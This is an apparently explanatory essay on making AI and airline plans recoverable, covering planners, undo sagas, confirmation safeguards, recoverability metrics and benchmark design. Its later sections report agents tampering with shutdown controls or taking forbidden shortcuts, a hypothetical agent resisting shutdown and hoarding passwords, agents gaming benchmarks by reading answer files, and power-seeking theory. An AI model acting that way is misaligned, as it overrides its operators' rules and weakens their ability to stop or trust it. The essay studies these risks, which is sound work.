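*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) studies planners that use a world model, a neural network that predicts the outcome of an action. Designers often train these models to minimise the squared error of their predictions, which makes the models predict the average outcome. If an agent crossing thin ice falls through half the time, the model predicts something between crossing and falling. The planner sends the agent across because the prediction doesn't include the fall as a possible outcome.

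An expected-value planner would avoid this mistake because it averages the number of steps each outcome takes, not the outcomes themselves. In Chowdhury and colleagues' example, crossing the ice takes 10 steps if the agent doesn't fall through. If it does, it is stuck until the episode ends at step 50. With a 50% chance of falling, the direct route takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps on average. A detour takes 20, so it is better whenever the chance of falling is above 25%.

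Their planner, CoLaP, makes this calculation by sampling eight futures for each plan and scoring each future by the estimated time to the goal. The estimated time from one state to another can differ from the time back, because an agent can fall through the ice in one step but cannot get out. CoLaP learns these estimates from recorded episodes, none of which shows an agent getting out.

CoLaP also lets the plan depend on what the agent will observe. Suppose two doors each lead to the goal in 10 steps, but one is locked. If the agent picks the wrong door, it needs 8 more steps to reach the other, so guessing takes 14 steps on average. Looking first at a switch that shows which door is locked takes 2 steps, for a total of 12. A planner that commits to one fixed sequence of actions can't use what the switch shows, so looking would only add 2 steps to its plan.

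Chowdhury and colleagues compared CoLaP with nine other methods on nine simulated tasks, with 200 attempts per task. The standard planner in the table uses the same world model with a single prediction. The last column shows the best result among the nine other methods, which include simplified versions of CoLaP.

| Task | Standard planner | CoLaP | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a room with thin ice | 75.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
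| Choose between two doors, one with a cracked floor | 39.0% | 83.5% | 79.0% |
| Cross a room despite random pushes (nothing irreversible) | 93.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Find the unlocked door | 0% | 71.0% | 68.5% |
| Reach past a thin patch that can break the arm | 60.5% | 92.0% | 79.0% |
| Reach past a wider patch | 57.0% | 90.5% | 79.5% |
| Push a block past a pit | 37.5% | 13.5% | 42.0% |
| Push a block without the pusher falling in | 46.0% | 50.5% | 65.5% |
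| Carry a cube past a hole | 0% | 0.5% | 32.5% |

CoLaP had the highest average, 66.8%, compared with 60.0% for the next best method and 45.4% for the standard planner. It did poorly on the three tasks that involved moving objects, where the planner fails even without the risk. Getting a block safely around the pit, for example, requires looking further ahead than the planner can.

On four of the tasks with irreversible outcomes, Chowdhury and colleagues also removed one part of CoLaP at a time. The average dropped from 91.4% to 70.1% without the sampled futures, and to 63.4% without the time-to-goal estimate. It dropped only to 88.9% without the branching plans, because the agent gets no warning to react to before a fall. For sudden failures, most of the benefit came from foreseeing and avoiding the risk. A prepared alternative helps more when the agent can find out in time that it needs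 one.

Planning this way takes much more computation per decision, but the extra computation alone doesn't explain the results. When the single-prediction planner searched over 20 times as many plans, it scored 12 to 26 points lower than CoLaP on those four tasks. The designers also used the simulator's position records to give the model extra training on moments just before a random event, which required them to know where chance mattered. CoLaP counts a failure only as lost time, so it treats a broken arm like any other way of missing the goal.

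### Preparing the undo steps in advance

A language-model agent can also prepare for failure by pairing each step with an action that compensates for it. Database designers call such a sequence a saga, and *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the idea to groups of AI agents working together. If the third step of a plan fails, the system carries out the compensating action for the second step and then the one for the first. It also records which steps depend on each other, so it can find the bookings that a cancelled flight affects and leave the others alone.

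The order of the steps affects how easily an agent can recover when one fails. Suppose an agent has to book a hotel with free cancellation, a train that costs $20 to cancel and a nonrefundable $400 flight. If it books the flight first and then finds no hotel, it loses $400. If it books the flight last and the flight is full, it cancels the train and the hotel and loses $20. Both orders cost the same if every booking succeeds, but the second is easier to recover from. The flight may sell out while the agent makes the other bookings, so it should first check that seats are available.

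Unlike a normal database transaction, a saga lets other people see and use the results of early steps before the whole job succeeds, so a later undo may damage their work. Compensation can also go wrong if the agent doesn't know which steps took effect. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes tools that carry out an action but return an error. An agent that tries again may then pay the same bill twice. The proposed remedy is to check whether the first attempt worked before repeating it, which made agents more reliable without changing the underlying model.

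Kang and colleagues included a simplified adaptation of the saga approach in their customer-service test. It raised the average score in seven of the 18 combinations, about as often as POLAR did, but also made the strongest airline agents perform worse. Because they adapted the approach, these results don't directly test Chang and Geng's system.

### Asking a person first

In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied which of an agent's actions most often accompany failure. They used τ-bench, in which agents help simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The airline tasks involve changing bookings and paying refunds, not scheduling flights. For each attempt, they separately counted the actions that changed state and those that only looked up information, then compared each count with that of a correct solution.

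In the airline setting, each extra or missing state-changing action was associated with an 87% to 96% drop in the odds of success, depending on the model. In the shop setting, the drop was 55% to 92%. For look-ups, it was at most 19%. Because these are drops in odds rather than probability, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time would succeed about 23% of the time after an 87% drop.

Part of this result follows from how the benchmark works. It mainly checks whether the database is correct at the end, so an extra refund usually means failure and an extra search usually doesn't. But mistaken changes also matter more than extra searches in much real work. Since state-changing actions made up only 14% to 18% of all steps, a designer can check the riskiest steps and leave most of the agent's work alone.

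Before each state-changing action, Cuadron and colleagues' safeguard reminds the agent of the relevant rules, describes the action in plain language and asks the user to confirm it. It also shortens the conversation history so that old confirmations don't distract the agent. The table shows success rates without and with the safeguard, on a version of the benchmark whose errors they had corrected.

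| Model | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 58.5% → 78.2% | 66.9% → 77.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% → 82.0% | 81.4% → 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.1% → 80.3% | 82.3% → 81.0% |

The safeguard helped the weakest model most. In a separate test of that model on the airline tasks, success rose from 58.0% to 68.0% with the reminders alone, 68.7% with the confirmations alone, and 78.7% with both. So the agent can get about half of the benefit from the reminders, without interrupting anyone.

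The benefit of asking is probably smaller with real people, because another language model played the customer and presumably read every request carefully. The safeguard also carries out the agent's next action after the customer replies, without asking again, so if the customer rejects an action and the agent's correction is wrong too, the correction still goes through.

A second AI model can do the checking instead, but it makes its own mistakes. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports that one such checker approved a payment because the agent claimed that a gift card would cover it. The card's balance was too low, and only the booking system's own check stopped the payment. Another checker rejected "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead" because the customer hadn't replied with just the word "yes". To avoid the first kind of mistake, a model or person approving an action should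 look up the facts rather than rely on the agent's description.

An agent can also stop when it is unsure, as *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* proposes. Stopping is safest before the first irreversible step, because an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave a bigger problem than one that finishes with a small error.

The agent also has to decide when a question is worth the interruption. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), a learning agent uses an estimate of reversibility to detect when it may be stuck and need a person's help. For an agent that asks before acting, a simple rule is to ask if

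p × q × L > c,

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, q is the chance that the person would notice, L is the loss that would be avoided and c is the cost of asking. Suppose p is 1%, q is 80% and each question costs $2 of someone's time. Asking before a deletion that could cost $10,000 is worth $80. Asking before a change that the agent could reverse for $20 is worth only 16 cents.

The value of asking depends heavily on q. If people get so many requests that they approve them without reading and notice only one mistake in a hundred, even the question about the deletion is worth only $1, less than it costs to ask. An agent that asks before every small change can therefore make its most important questions not worth asking.

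## How can the recoverability of a plan be measured?

The direct way to measure recoverability is to disrupt a plan, let the agent or airline repair it, and record the resources the repair uses. That takes a lot of work, so many studies instead count features that should make repairs easier, such as spare minutes or possible aircraft swaps. These counts are proxy measures, and the results of real or simulated repairs are outcome measures. A plan can score well on a proxy measure and still be hard to repair, so a designer needs outcome measures to tell whether a penalty or a hard limit has made an agent's plans more recoverable.

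### What each measure misses

| Measure | Type | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Total slack | Proxy | Whether the slack is where delays occur |
| Number of swap options | Proxy | Whether the swaps help, and whether several need the same spare aircraft |
| Share of reversible actions | Proxy | How much harm the other actions can do |
| Share of disruptions recovered within budget | Outcome | How far over budget the failures went |
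| Distribution of recovery cost | Outcome | The nominal cost, and disasters too rare to appear in the test |
| Time to recover | Outcome | Losses in the meantime, and any outside help |
| Loss against the best plan in hindsight | Outcome | What the planner could have known beforehand |

Proxies are useful because a planner can calculate them before anything goes wrong. But they count opportunities that can overlap. If ten aircraft could each swap with the same spare aircraft, the schedule has ten swap options, but controllers can use only one.

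A single outcome measure can mislead too. Suppose the recovery budget is 50. One plan's repairs always cost 49, so it recovers within budget every time. Another plan's repairs cost 10 nine times out of ten and 51 the tenth time, so it recovers within budget only 90% of the time, although its average repair costs about 14. Time to recover has a different weakness, because it doesn't show whether the plan recovered under the original rules. IndiGo returned to a normal number of flights within days, but only after the regulator had suspended two rules.

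A plan's loss against the best plan in hindsight is its cost minus the cost of the cheapest plan for what actually happened. In the earlier example of three airline plans, a day with a delay costs 250 under A, 146 under B and 130 under C. C is cheapest that day, so the loss is 120 for A and 16 for B. On an ordinary day A is cheapest, and the loss is 6 for B and 30 for C. With a 10% chance of delay, the average loss is 12 for A, 7 for B and 27 for C.

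Those averages rank the plans in the same order as their average total costs, because the calculation subtracts the same 103 from each. The hindsight calculation is more useful for judging a single bad day. If the day would have been expensive under any plan, as Froyland and colleagues found for their worst scenarios, the loss is small despite the high total cost.

### More protection, worse results

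Research on aircraft routes shows how much a proxy can differ from the outcome. *Robust optimization* (Marla, Vaze and Barnhart, 2018) compares three kinds of model for choosing which aircraft flies which sequence of flights. The first is Lan, Clarke and Barnhart's method, which minimises average propagated delay. The second, a "chance-constrained" model, requires each flight to have at least a set probability of avoiding a long delay. The third, an "extreme-value" model, applies Bertsimas and Sim's method to protect the schedule against a chosen number of extreme delays.

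The numbers here come from the 2010 thesis in which Marla first tested these approaches, on networks of 38 and 50 daily flights at a major US airline. Marla chose the routes using 19 days of records and tested them on 22 days from the following month. The test passed delays along each route without swaps or cancellations, because airlines repair schedules in different ways and picking one could have biased the comparison. It therefore measured robustness, not recoverability, but the problem it revealed affects proxies for both.

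The chance-constrained and extreme-value models each let the planner set the level of protection. The table shows the results for the 50-flight network as Marla raised that level. The airline's own routes led to 1,100 disrupted passengers in the same test.

| Model | Protection setting | Passengers disrupted | Compared with the airline's routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance-constrained | 90% | 1,025 | −7% |
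| Chance-constrained | 92% | 1,209 | +10% |
| Chance-constrained | 94% | 987 | −10% |
| Extreme-value | 1 | 1,222 | +11% |
| Extreme-value | 2 | 987 | −10% |
| Extreme-value | 3 | 1,353 | +23% |

In the extreme-value model, the highest setting gave the worst plan in the table. In the chance-constrained model, the highest setting did best, but the middle one did worse than the lowest. This is partly because the setting is only a minimum. A plan that gives every flight a 94% chance also meets a 90% requirement, but nothing in the model favors it over a plan that barely qualifies, so the result depends partly on which qualifying plan the software happens to find.

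Marla then changed both models to maximize protection. Each now produced routes that disrupted 987 passengers, compared with 986 for Lan, Clarke and Barnhart's method. But the extreme-value model had at least two solutions with the same top score. Both protected 44 of the 50 flights against the worst delays on record, yet the second disrupted 1,056 passengers and had 2,091 more minutes of delay over the 22 days. The two scored the same because the score depends on whether a flight has ever had a long delay on a given route, not on how often.

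Those two solutions differed little on very long delays. About 99% of flights were no more than three hours late under either one, so an airline that cared only about such delays would have had little reason to prefer one over the other.

Most routes had little propagated delay on most days and a great deal on a few, so the average corresponded to a fairly bad day, around the 85th to 90th percentile. This is probably part of why minimising the average did so well. That method also ran in ten seconds, while one version of the extreme-value model took up to ten hours per attempt.

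Marla found that no model is best for all data and all measures of success. In Illinois News Bureau's *New aircraft-scheduling models may ease air travel frustrations*, which covers the 2018 study, Marla adds that the choice of model also depends on what regulators, passengers and airlines care about most. That study found that controlling ordinary daily delays helped passengers most. The improved models in the thesis can't be ranked, because their results of 986 and 987 disrupted passengers are effectively tied.

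### A simulation with no clear winner

*Proactive Airline Disruption Management* (Hinsenveld, 2024) comes closer to measuring recoverability, because a repair program responded to each disruption. Hinsenveld, a master's student at Delft University of Technology, made 24 variants of a large European airline's intercontinental schedule, which had 396 flights over three days. Ten variants had more slack at the airline's hub, ten had more slack at the other airports, and four had extra reserve aircraft and crews.

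Each schedule faced five disruptions:

- an ordinary day with small delays
- a morning of late arrivals at the hub
- a morning of late departures from the hub
- maintenance that overran
- five aircraft out of service away from the hub.

The repair program then delayed flights, cancelled them or swapped aircraft to keep the cost as low as possible.

The schedules performed almost equally well. Averaged over the five disruptions, between 91.1% and 92.5% of flights left within 15 minutes of their scheduled time, and the airline operated 99.6% or 99.7% of its flights. Propagated delay varied more, but without a pattern. It was 787 minutes in the original schedule, 750 with one extra reserve aircraft, 876 with two, 829 with three and 723 with four. Doubling the slack at the hub cut the delay to 697 minutes, but increasing the slack by 90% raised the delay to 812.

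Based on these results, Hinsenveld advises against adding slack or reserves, because both leave room for fewer flights. But Hinsenveld also expects that both do help, and that a better simulation might show it. That expectation seems right, because the test was too noisy to detect a moderate benefit. To fit in the extra slack, the software changed departure times and dropped flights, so each variant differed from the original schedule in many ways. Going from 90% to 100% more hub slack changed the delay by 115 minutes, which is more than the difference between the original schedule and any of the variants. Hinsenveld also tested only one example of each kind of disruption and picked the affected flights by hand. A fairer test would keep the flights fixed and run each schedule through hundreds of random days.

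The choice of outcomes may also have hidden some of the benefit. The repair program minimised cost, but the study reports punctuality, delay and cancellations. If a late flight has few connecting passengers, the program leaves it late to save the price of a swap, so a cheaper repair can mean more minutes of delay. Percentages can also mislead. The share of flights operated fell slightly in some of the smaller schedules even though the number of cancellations stayed the same.

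### Counting reversible actions

For software agents, an obvious proxy is the share of actions that the agent can undo. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, define a "reversibility ratio":

ρ = tools that change nothing or that the agent can exactly undo ÷ all tools available for the task.

The remaining tools are either compensable or irreversible. Zhai and colleagues want to know how well an agent can adapt when the user changes the request halfway through a job. If an earlier action conflicts with the new request and the agent can exactly undo it, the change usually causes little loss. If the action is only compensable, the change always causes some loss, and if it is irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the new request. These outcomes follow from the definitions. A better planner can't avoid them once the agent has acted, but designers can add a cancel function to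 a tool or move irreversible steps later in the job.

Zhai and colleagues also propose a repair rule. The agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, keeps everything before it, and undoes and redoes the rest. They prove that going back to any other point would cost at least as much, if going back further never costs less and only conflicts with those two kinds of action matter.

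The rule was tested with the language model DeepSeek-V3, which planned events, arranged travel and published reports using simulated tools. As soon as the model had taken an action it couldn't exactly undo, the user made a request that contradicted that action. Each method was run 144 times, and a separate copy of the model graded each final result from 1 to 5.

| Response to the new request | Quality | Completed steps discarded |
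|---|---|---|
| Know about it from the start (the ideal) | 3.79 | 0 |
| Go back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.8 |
| Start again | 3.17 | 11.4 |
| Continue without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 |

The rule produced about the same quality as starting again and discarded far less work. With a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, it did worse, scoring 2.07 for quality against 2.48 for starting again and 2.08 for ignoring the request. An evaluator who counted only discarded steps would have missed the lower quality, because the rule discarded just one step per run with that model.

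The reversibility ratio was a weak predictor of how well the agent adapted. With DeepSeek-V3, the rule fell short of the ideal by 0.19 points when the ratio was 1, by 0.77 at 0.75, by 0.68 at 0.5 and by 0.44 at 0.25. The last figure comes from the scores in Zhai and colleagues' table, but their text gives it as 0.87. By the table's scores, the shortfall was larger when the agent had any tools whose effects it couldn't exactly undo, but having more of them didn't increase it further.

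They also infer from the ratio that at least (1 − ρ) × n of an agent's n steps will have unavoidable costs. That would be true if the agent used all its tools equally often and the new request conflicted with every step it couldn't exactly undo. But real agents may use some tools much more often than others, for example by looking up fifty prices and making one payment.

More seriously, the ratio gives every tool the same weight. For example, an agent with 19 tools that only read data and one that sends payments would have a ratio of 0.95. An agent with ten tools that only read data and ten that make bookings, which can be cancelled for $5 each, would have a ratio of 0.5. If the first agent typically sends one irreversible $50,000 payment per job, and 1% of these payments are wrong, its mistakes cost an average of $500 per job. If the second typically makes ten bookings per job, and 10% of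 them are wrong, its mistakes cost an average of $5. The first agent's owner could raise its ratio to 0.975 without reducing this cost by adding 20 more tools that only read data.

A better proxy adds up, over all the tools,

number of uses × chance that a use needs undoing × cost of undoing it or living with it.

Reporting the largest possible single loss also makes sense, since an average of $500 doesn't reveal that one mistake costs $50,000. This proxy needs estimates that the ratio does not. The chance of a mistake is hard to know for a new task, but even rough estimates would rank these two agents correctly.

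### What tests of AI agents measure now

Few tests of AI agents measure recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found that researchers study rollback as a mechanism but almost never as a "measured capability". It also found no benchmark for comparing rollback methods. It recommends injecting faults such as corrupted data, half-finished writes and retries with expired permissions, then recording how often the agent recovers, how much it loses and what resources recovery takes.

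Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* covers a small part of recoverability. It rates 15 agents on twelve measures of consistency, predictability, robustness and safety. One of these measures, fault robustness, concerns technical failures. On it, 12 of the 15 agents score at least 0.95 out of 1. One agent has a perfect score but solves only 16.7% of its tasks, so the measure presumably compares each agent's results under faults with its own normal results.

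None of the twelve measures covers the cost of a recovery, the time it takes or the agent's ability to undo its own changes. An agent can recover from a failed search by repeating it, but recovering from a duplicate payment is much harder. Incorrect charges and refunds are the most common safety violations in the tracker.

Consistency can't be used to measure recovery either. The tracker calculates the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always fails therefore scores 1, which is higher than the 0.64 scored by an agent that succeeds in 90% of runs.

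*UndoBench* (2026) tests recovery directly, with 36 workflows and 36 faults in eight business areas. The faults occur at different points before and after the agent changes an outside system. To separate recovery from ordinary skill, the benchmark measures recovery only on tasks the agent can do when nothing goes wrong. Otherwise, an agent that can't do a task at all would count as bad at recovering from faults in it.

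Conditional recovery rates are hard to compare when agents differ in skill. Suppose one agent can complete 30 workflows and recovers in 15 of them, while another can complete 18 and recovers in 12. The second has the higher rate, 67% against 50%, but its 18 workflows may be the easy ones. It is fairer to compare the agents on the workflows both can complete.

A repair method can also do well on one measure and worse on another. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) studies agents that act on wrong stored information. It measures whether the agent recovers, whether the error comes back, whether the repair leaves correct memories alone, and how much the repair costs. In one test, agents recovered in 74.0% of cases with a method that relied on a language model's judgement and in 73.3% with the paper's own method. But the error came back in 10.8% of cases with the first method and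 9.1% with the second. The paper's method also preserved every correct memory and cost less.

### A test for an AI planner

A company that wants to compare two planners could test them as follows.

1. Fix the task, the starting state and the standard for a finished job. Otherwise a planner can look recoverable because it attempted less.
2. Run each plan without disruptions and record its nominal cost, including computing and the time of anyone who has to approve a step.
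3. Inject the same disruptions into each plan at set points. It is best to define these points by progress on the task, such as "half the records are on the new server", because step 7 of one plan may correspond to step 12 of another.
4. Let the actual recovery procedure run, with the permissions, backups and staff that would be available in practice. Record its cost, how long it takes and what remains lost.
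5. Include some kinds of disruption that the planners' designers didn't know about, and report those results separately.
6. Plot each planner's recoverability premium against the share of disruptions from which it recovers within budget.

In an invented example, planners X and Y each face 20 disruptions, with a recovery budget of 50.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal cost | 100 | 108 |
| Recovered within budget | 11 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
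| Cost of each recovery within budget | 15 | 10 |
| Cost of each recovery over budget | 115 | 110 |
| Mean recovery cost | 60 | 20 |

On the plot, X has a premium of 0 and recovers 55% of the time, and Y has a premium of 8 and recovers 90% of the time. A third planner with a premium of 12 and a recovery rate of 85% would not be worth considering, because Y has a lower premium and recovers more often.

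Whether X or Y costs less overall depends on how often disruptions occur. If a share q of runs has one disruption, X costs 100 + 60q on average and Y costs 108 + 20q. These are equal when q = 8 ÷ 40, so Y costs less if more than 20% of runs are disrupted. The test doesn't measure q, because it disrupts every run on purpose. q has to be estimated from records of real work or, for a new task, guessed.

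The company also has to let each recovery finish, however much it costs. Suppose the testers stop any trial that reaches the budget of 50 and record its cost as 50. X's mean recovery cost then appears to be about 31 and Y's 14. The apparent saving from Y falls from 40 to 17, and Y seems worthwhile only if disruptions occur in nearly half of all runs.

### How many trials are enough?

Twenty trials give only rough estimates. The 95% confidence interval for X's recovery rate runs from about 34% to 74%, and for Y's from about 70% to 97%. Y probably does recover more often than X, but its advantage could be anywhere from about 7 to 57 percentage points.

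The break-even point is just as uncertain. With the costs in the table, the 95% interval for Y's saving per disruption is roughly 14 to 66, so the break-even point could be anywhere from 12% to 58% of runs. A company that expects disruptions in 30% of runs can't tell from this test whether Y is worth its premium. With 200 trials per planner and the same averages, the range would narrow to 17% to 25%, and the company could choose Y with some confidence.

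Because both planners face the same disruptions, the testers can also compare them case by case. Suppose Y recovered every time X did, and in seven other cases as well. If the planners were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance only 1.6% of the time. If instead Y recovered in nine cases where X failed, and failed in two where X recovered, the probability would be 6.5%. X recovers 11 times and Y 18 times in both examples, so the testers learn more by recording which disruptions each planner failed on.

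Measuring the risk of rare disasters takes far more trials. If a planner gets through 20 disruptions without permanently losing any data, its true rate of permanent loss could still be as high as 14%. Testers would need about 300 trials without a loss to bring that upper limit down to 1%. Examining the irreversible steps one by one is usually more practical than waiting for a test to reveal the worst outcomes.

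### How a good score can mislead

An easy mistake is to test a planner on the same disruptions its designers used to build it. Marla avoided this by testing on data from a later month. Li (2015), in *Empirical investigations of properties of robust aircraft routing models*, used cross-validation on networks of 50 and 165 flights. Li divided the recorded days into groups, chose routes using all but one group, tested them on the group left out, and repeated this for each group.

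Cross-validation shows whether a plan copes with new days, but those days mostly contain the same kinds of trouble. An agent tested only on dropped connections and full disks may handle a new dropped connection and still fail when a password expires. The test should therefore hold out whole kinds of disruption.

A backup that a company has never restored can also give it false confidence. The file may be incomplete, or the agent may lack permission to write it back. Even a perfect backup may take too long to restore. Copying two terabytes at 100 megabytes a second takes about five and a half hours, but the budget might allow only two hours without the database. A test that restores the data would find these problems on the first attempt, while checking that the plan includes a backup step would miss them all.

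A planner can also learn to score well without making its plans more recoverable. If training rewards total slack, the planner can add idle time where it interferes least with the schedule, such as after an aircraft's last flight of the day. If training rewards the share of reversible actions, the planner can raise that share by reading the same file repeatedly.

Outcome tests are harder to cheat, but agents can still exploit them. Princeton's team checked its own tests and found three ways agents could get the correct answers. The answer was in a file the agent could open, the benchmark's name appeared in file paths, and agents had gone to websites that listed the answers. In a recovery test, an agent that can read the list of planned faults has a similar advantage.

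Fixed injection points are another weakness. If testers never disrupt the last fifth of a job, a planner can learn to put every irreversible step there. Some of those steps belong late in the plan, but others will be there only because that part is never tested. Testers can prevent this by choosing some injection points at random and allowing disruptions during the final steps.

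## Can keeping options open do harm?

Keeping options open can do harm if an AI system protects its own options at people's expense, or waits while a problem gets worse. People and agents may also take more risks once they can undo their mistakes. Slack costs money too, so a company that pays for it may lose business to one that doesn't.

### Whose options?

If an agent moving a customer database tried to keep as many of its own options open as possible, it would hold on to its administrator password, store extra copies of the data and resist shutdown. Each of these actions might help it finish the job, but they would also make it harder for the company to stop it.

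Alexander Turner, who helped develop the attainable utility penalty, proved with Smith and colleagues in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019) that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open.

In a toy example, an agent has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to one end state, in which the agent is switched off. The right door leads to a room where the agent can pick any of three other end states. Each end state lasts forever, so only its reward matters. If the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the best end state is behind the right door three times in four.

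The theorem doesn't need random rewards. Any four different rewards, such as 9, 4, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and 18 of those put the largest reward behind the right door. Turner and colleagues say that optimal agents "tend to" choose an action if it is optimal under at least as many of these assignments as the alternative. They define power roughly as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the left door gives a power of 0.5 and the right door 0.75.

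The result about end states depends on several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The agent follows an optimal policy and maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so the cost of getting to an end state doesn't matter.
- The larger set of end states contains a copy of the smaller one.
- Every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally.

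Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over to real tasks, though they acknowledge that most such tasks are only partly observable, that trained policies are rarely optimal and that designers try to choose good rewards. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli later dropped the assumption of optimality and found similar tendencies in many kinds of decision-maker, as long as changing the goal can redirect the system's behavior. But more power isn't always better for the agent. In a counterexample from Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), one action leads to a power of 3/4 but is optimal only a third of the time, while another leads to a power of 2/3 and is optimal two thirds of the time.

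Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that we can learn little about trained systems from the theorem. An agent acts on the values it has, and training doesn't pick those values at random from all the possible rearrangements. Someone who would help an old lady across the street and never rob her could not easily have ended up with those two values swapped. Valuing power also doesn't mean pursuing it by any means. Most people find money useful, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it.

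Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how the modeller divides up the world. In a simplified version of the example, designers replace the single off state with nine harmless ones, in which the agent only counts sheep. Nine of the twelve end states are now behind the left door, so by the same reasoning the agent will usually choose that door. Either designers can remove the danger this easily, or a capable agent would see that the nine states are practically the same, in which case counting states is a poor way to predict its choice. The second answer seems right, which weakens the theorem as a forecast but doesn't show that trained agents will accept shutdown.

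*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a weaker claim. Power is useful for a very wide range of goals, but without knowing an agent's goals, it is often impossible to say which of its options gives it more power. The prediction that an agent will pursue power is stronger if the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

Current agents show some of this behaviour in tests, but not much. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) had language models work as system administrators and estimated rates of power-seeking from 0 to about 5%, depending on the model. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models office tasks with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's budget or tampering with the controls that would shut down a machine. The models took the shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs,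 and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of those cases.

Whether the agent had another way to finish mattered most. Agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the rules prohibited it and the official procedure worked, and in 37 of 210 when the official procedure was blocked. Telling them that the task was critical made no difference. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, providing an approved way to report that the task was blocked cut the shortcuts from 13 of 18 runs to 4. A reminder of the policy worked equally well. The agents seem to have taken shortcuts to finish the task rather than to gain power for its own sake, so a safe way to give up is a useful protection.

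By keeping its own options open, an agent can also reduce those of the people it affects. When an airline waits until the last minute to cancel a flight, for example, its passengers lose alternatives as seats on other airlines sell out. Attainable utility preservation partly addresses this problem by penalising an agent for gaining options as well as losing them, which discourages it from gathering resources. Relative reachability penalises only losses.

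Protecting one person's options can reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), Yang, Cakmak and colleagues simulated an assistant, a user and a bystander on a small grid with movable boxes. They measured how much the bystander's next three moves influenced what happened. The table shows how often the bystander had less influence with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

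| What the assistant could do | Trained to widen the user's options | Trained to infer and serve the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants blocked the bystander's way. Others left the bystander trapped in a corner because opening it wouldn't help the user. These did no active harm, and the random assistant scored better only because it sometimes moved the box by accident. Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to widen both people's options. In 106 layouts where the earlier kind of assistant had reduced the bystander's influence, the new one increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user achieved less. This conflict between helping the user and preserving the bystander's options will also arise in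 real settings, though the percentages probably won't carry over because real settings are less cramped than a five-by-five grid.

This objection defeats a simple version of recoverability, in which the agent preserves its own options, but not a version based on what the affected people can still do, including correcting or stopping the agent. One test is to switch the agent off halfway through a job and see whether the staff can restore the system without it. They can do that only if they control the backups and passwords.

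### When waiting does the damage

On 20 December 2025, a power cut shut off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some taxis waited so long that they added to the congestion.

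Fortune (2025) reported that some of the cars stopped in intersections and forced other drivers to swerve around them. Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam might have required moving particular cars first. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of stalled robotaxis would be dangerous in an earthquake, flood or fire. Each request for confirmation was a precaution, but together the requests overloaded the people answering them, much as crew changes overloaded Southwest's schedulers.

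Waiting can also make repairs more expensive. Suppose an agent sees signs of malware on 10 of a company's computers. If the alarm is real, the number of infected computers will double every 15 minutes, and each costs $1,000 to rebuild. Cutting off the network would stop the spread but permanently destroy $20,000 worth of work. If the agent waits an hour for a manager to check and the alarm is real, 160 computers will need rebuilding instead of 10.

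Let p be the chance that the alarm is real. Acting immediately costs $20,000 + p × $10,000 on average. Waiting an hour costs p × $180,000, because the manager cuts off the network only if the alarm is real. The agent should therefore act immediately if p is above about 12%, even though this is the step it can't undo. Whether an agent should wait for approval also depends on how fast someone will answer. If the manager could answer in 15 minutes, only 20 computers would be infected by then, and the agent should wait unless p is above 67%.

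A penalty that uses inaction as its baseline gets this wrong, because it counts the destroyed work but not the other 150 infected computers. People often make a similar mistake when they judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from failing to act. Psychologists call this omission bias, and *OMIT the Action* (2026) tests language models for it.

A car stopped in an intersection isn't in an acceptable state, so recoverability doesn't require an agent to freeze. Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park. It is also giving them more information about power cuts so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. Whether crossing more decisively makes the cars safer depends on how many mistakes the confirmation checks had caught, and Waymo doesn't report that number.

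Waiting can be dangerous, which is a reason not to use inaction as the standard of safety. Designers need to define a safe stopping point for each kind of task, set a time limit for each question the agent asks, and decide beforehand what the agent may do if nobody answers.

### Does an undo button invite mistakes?

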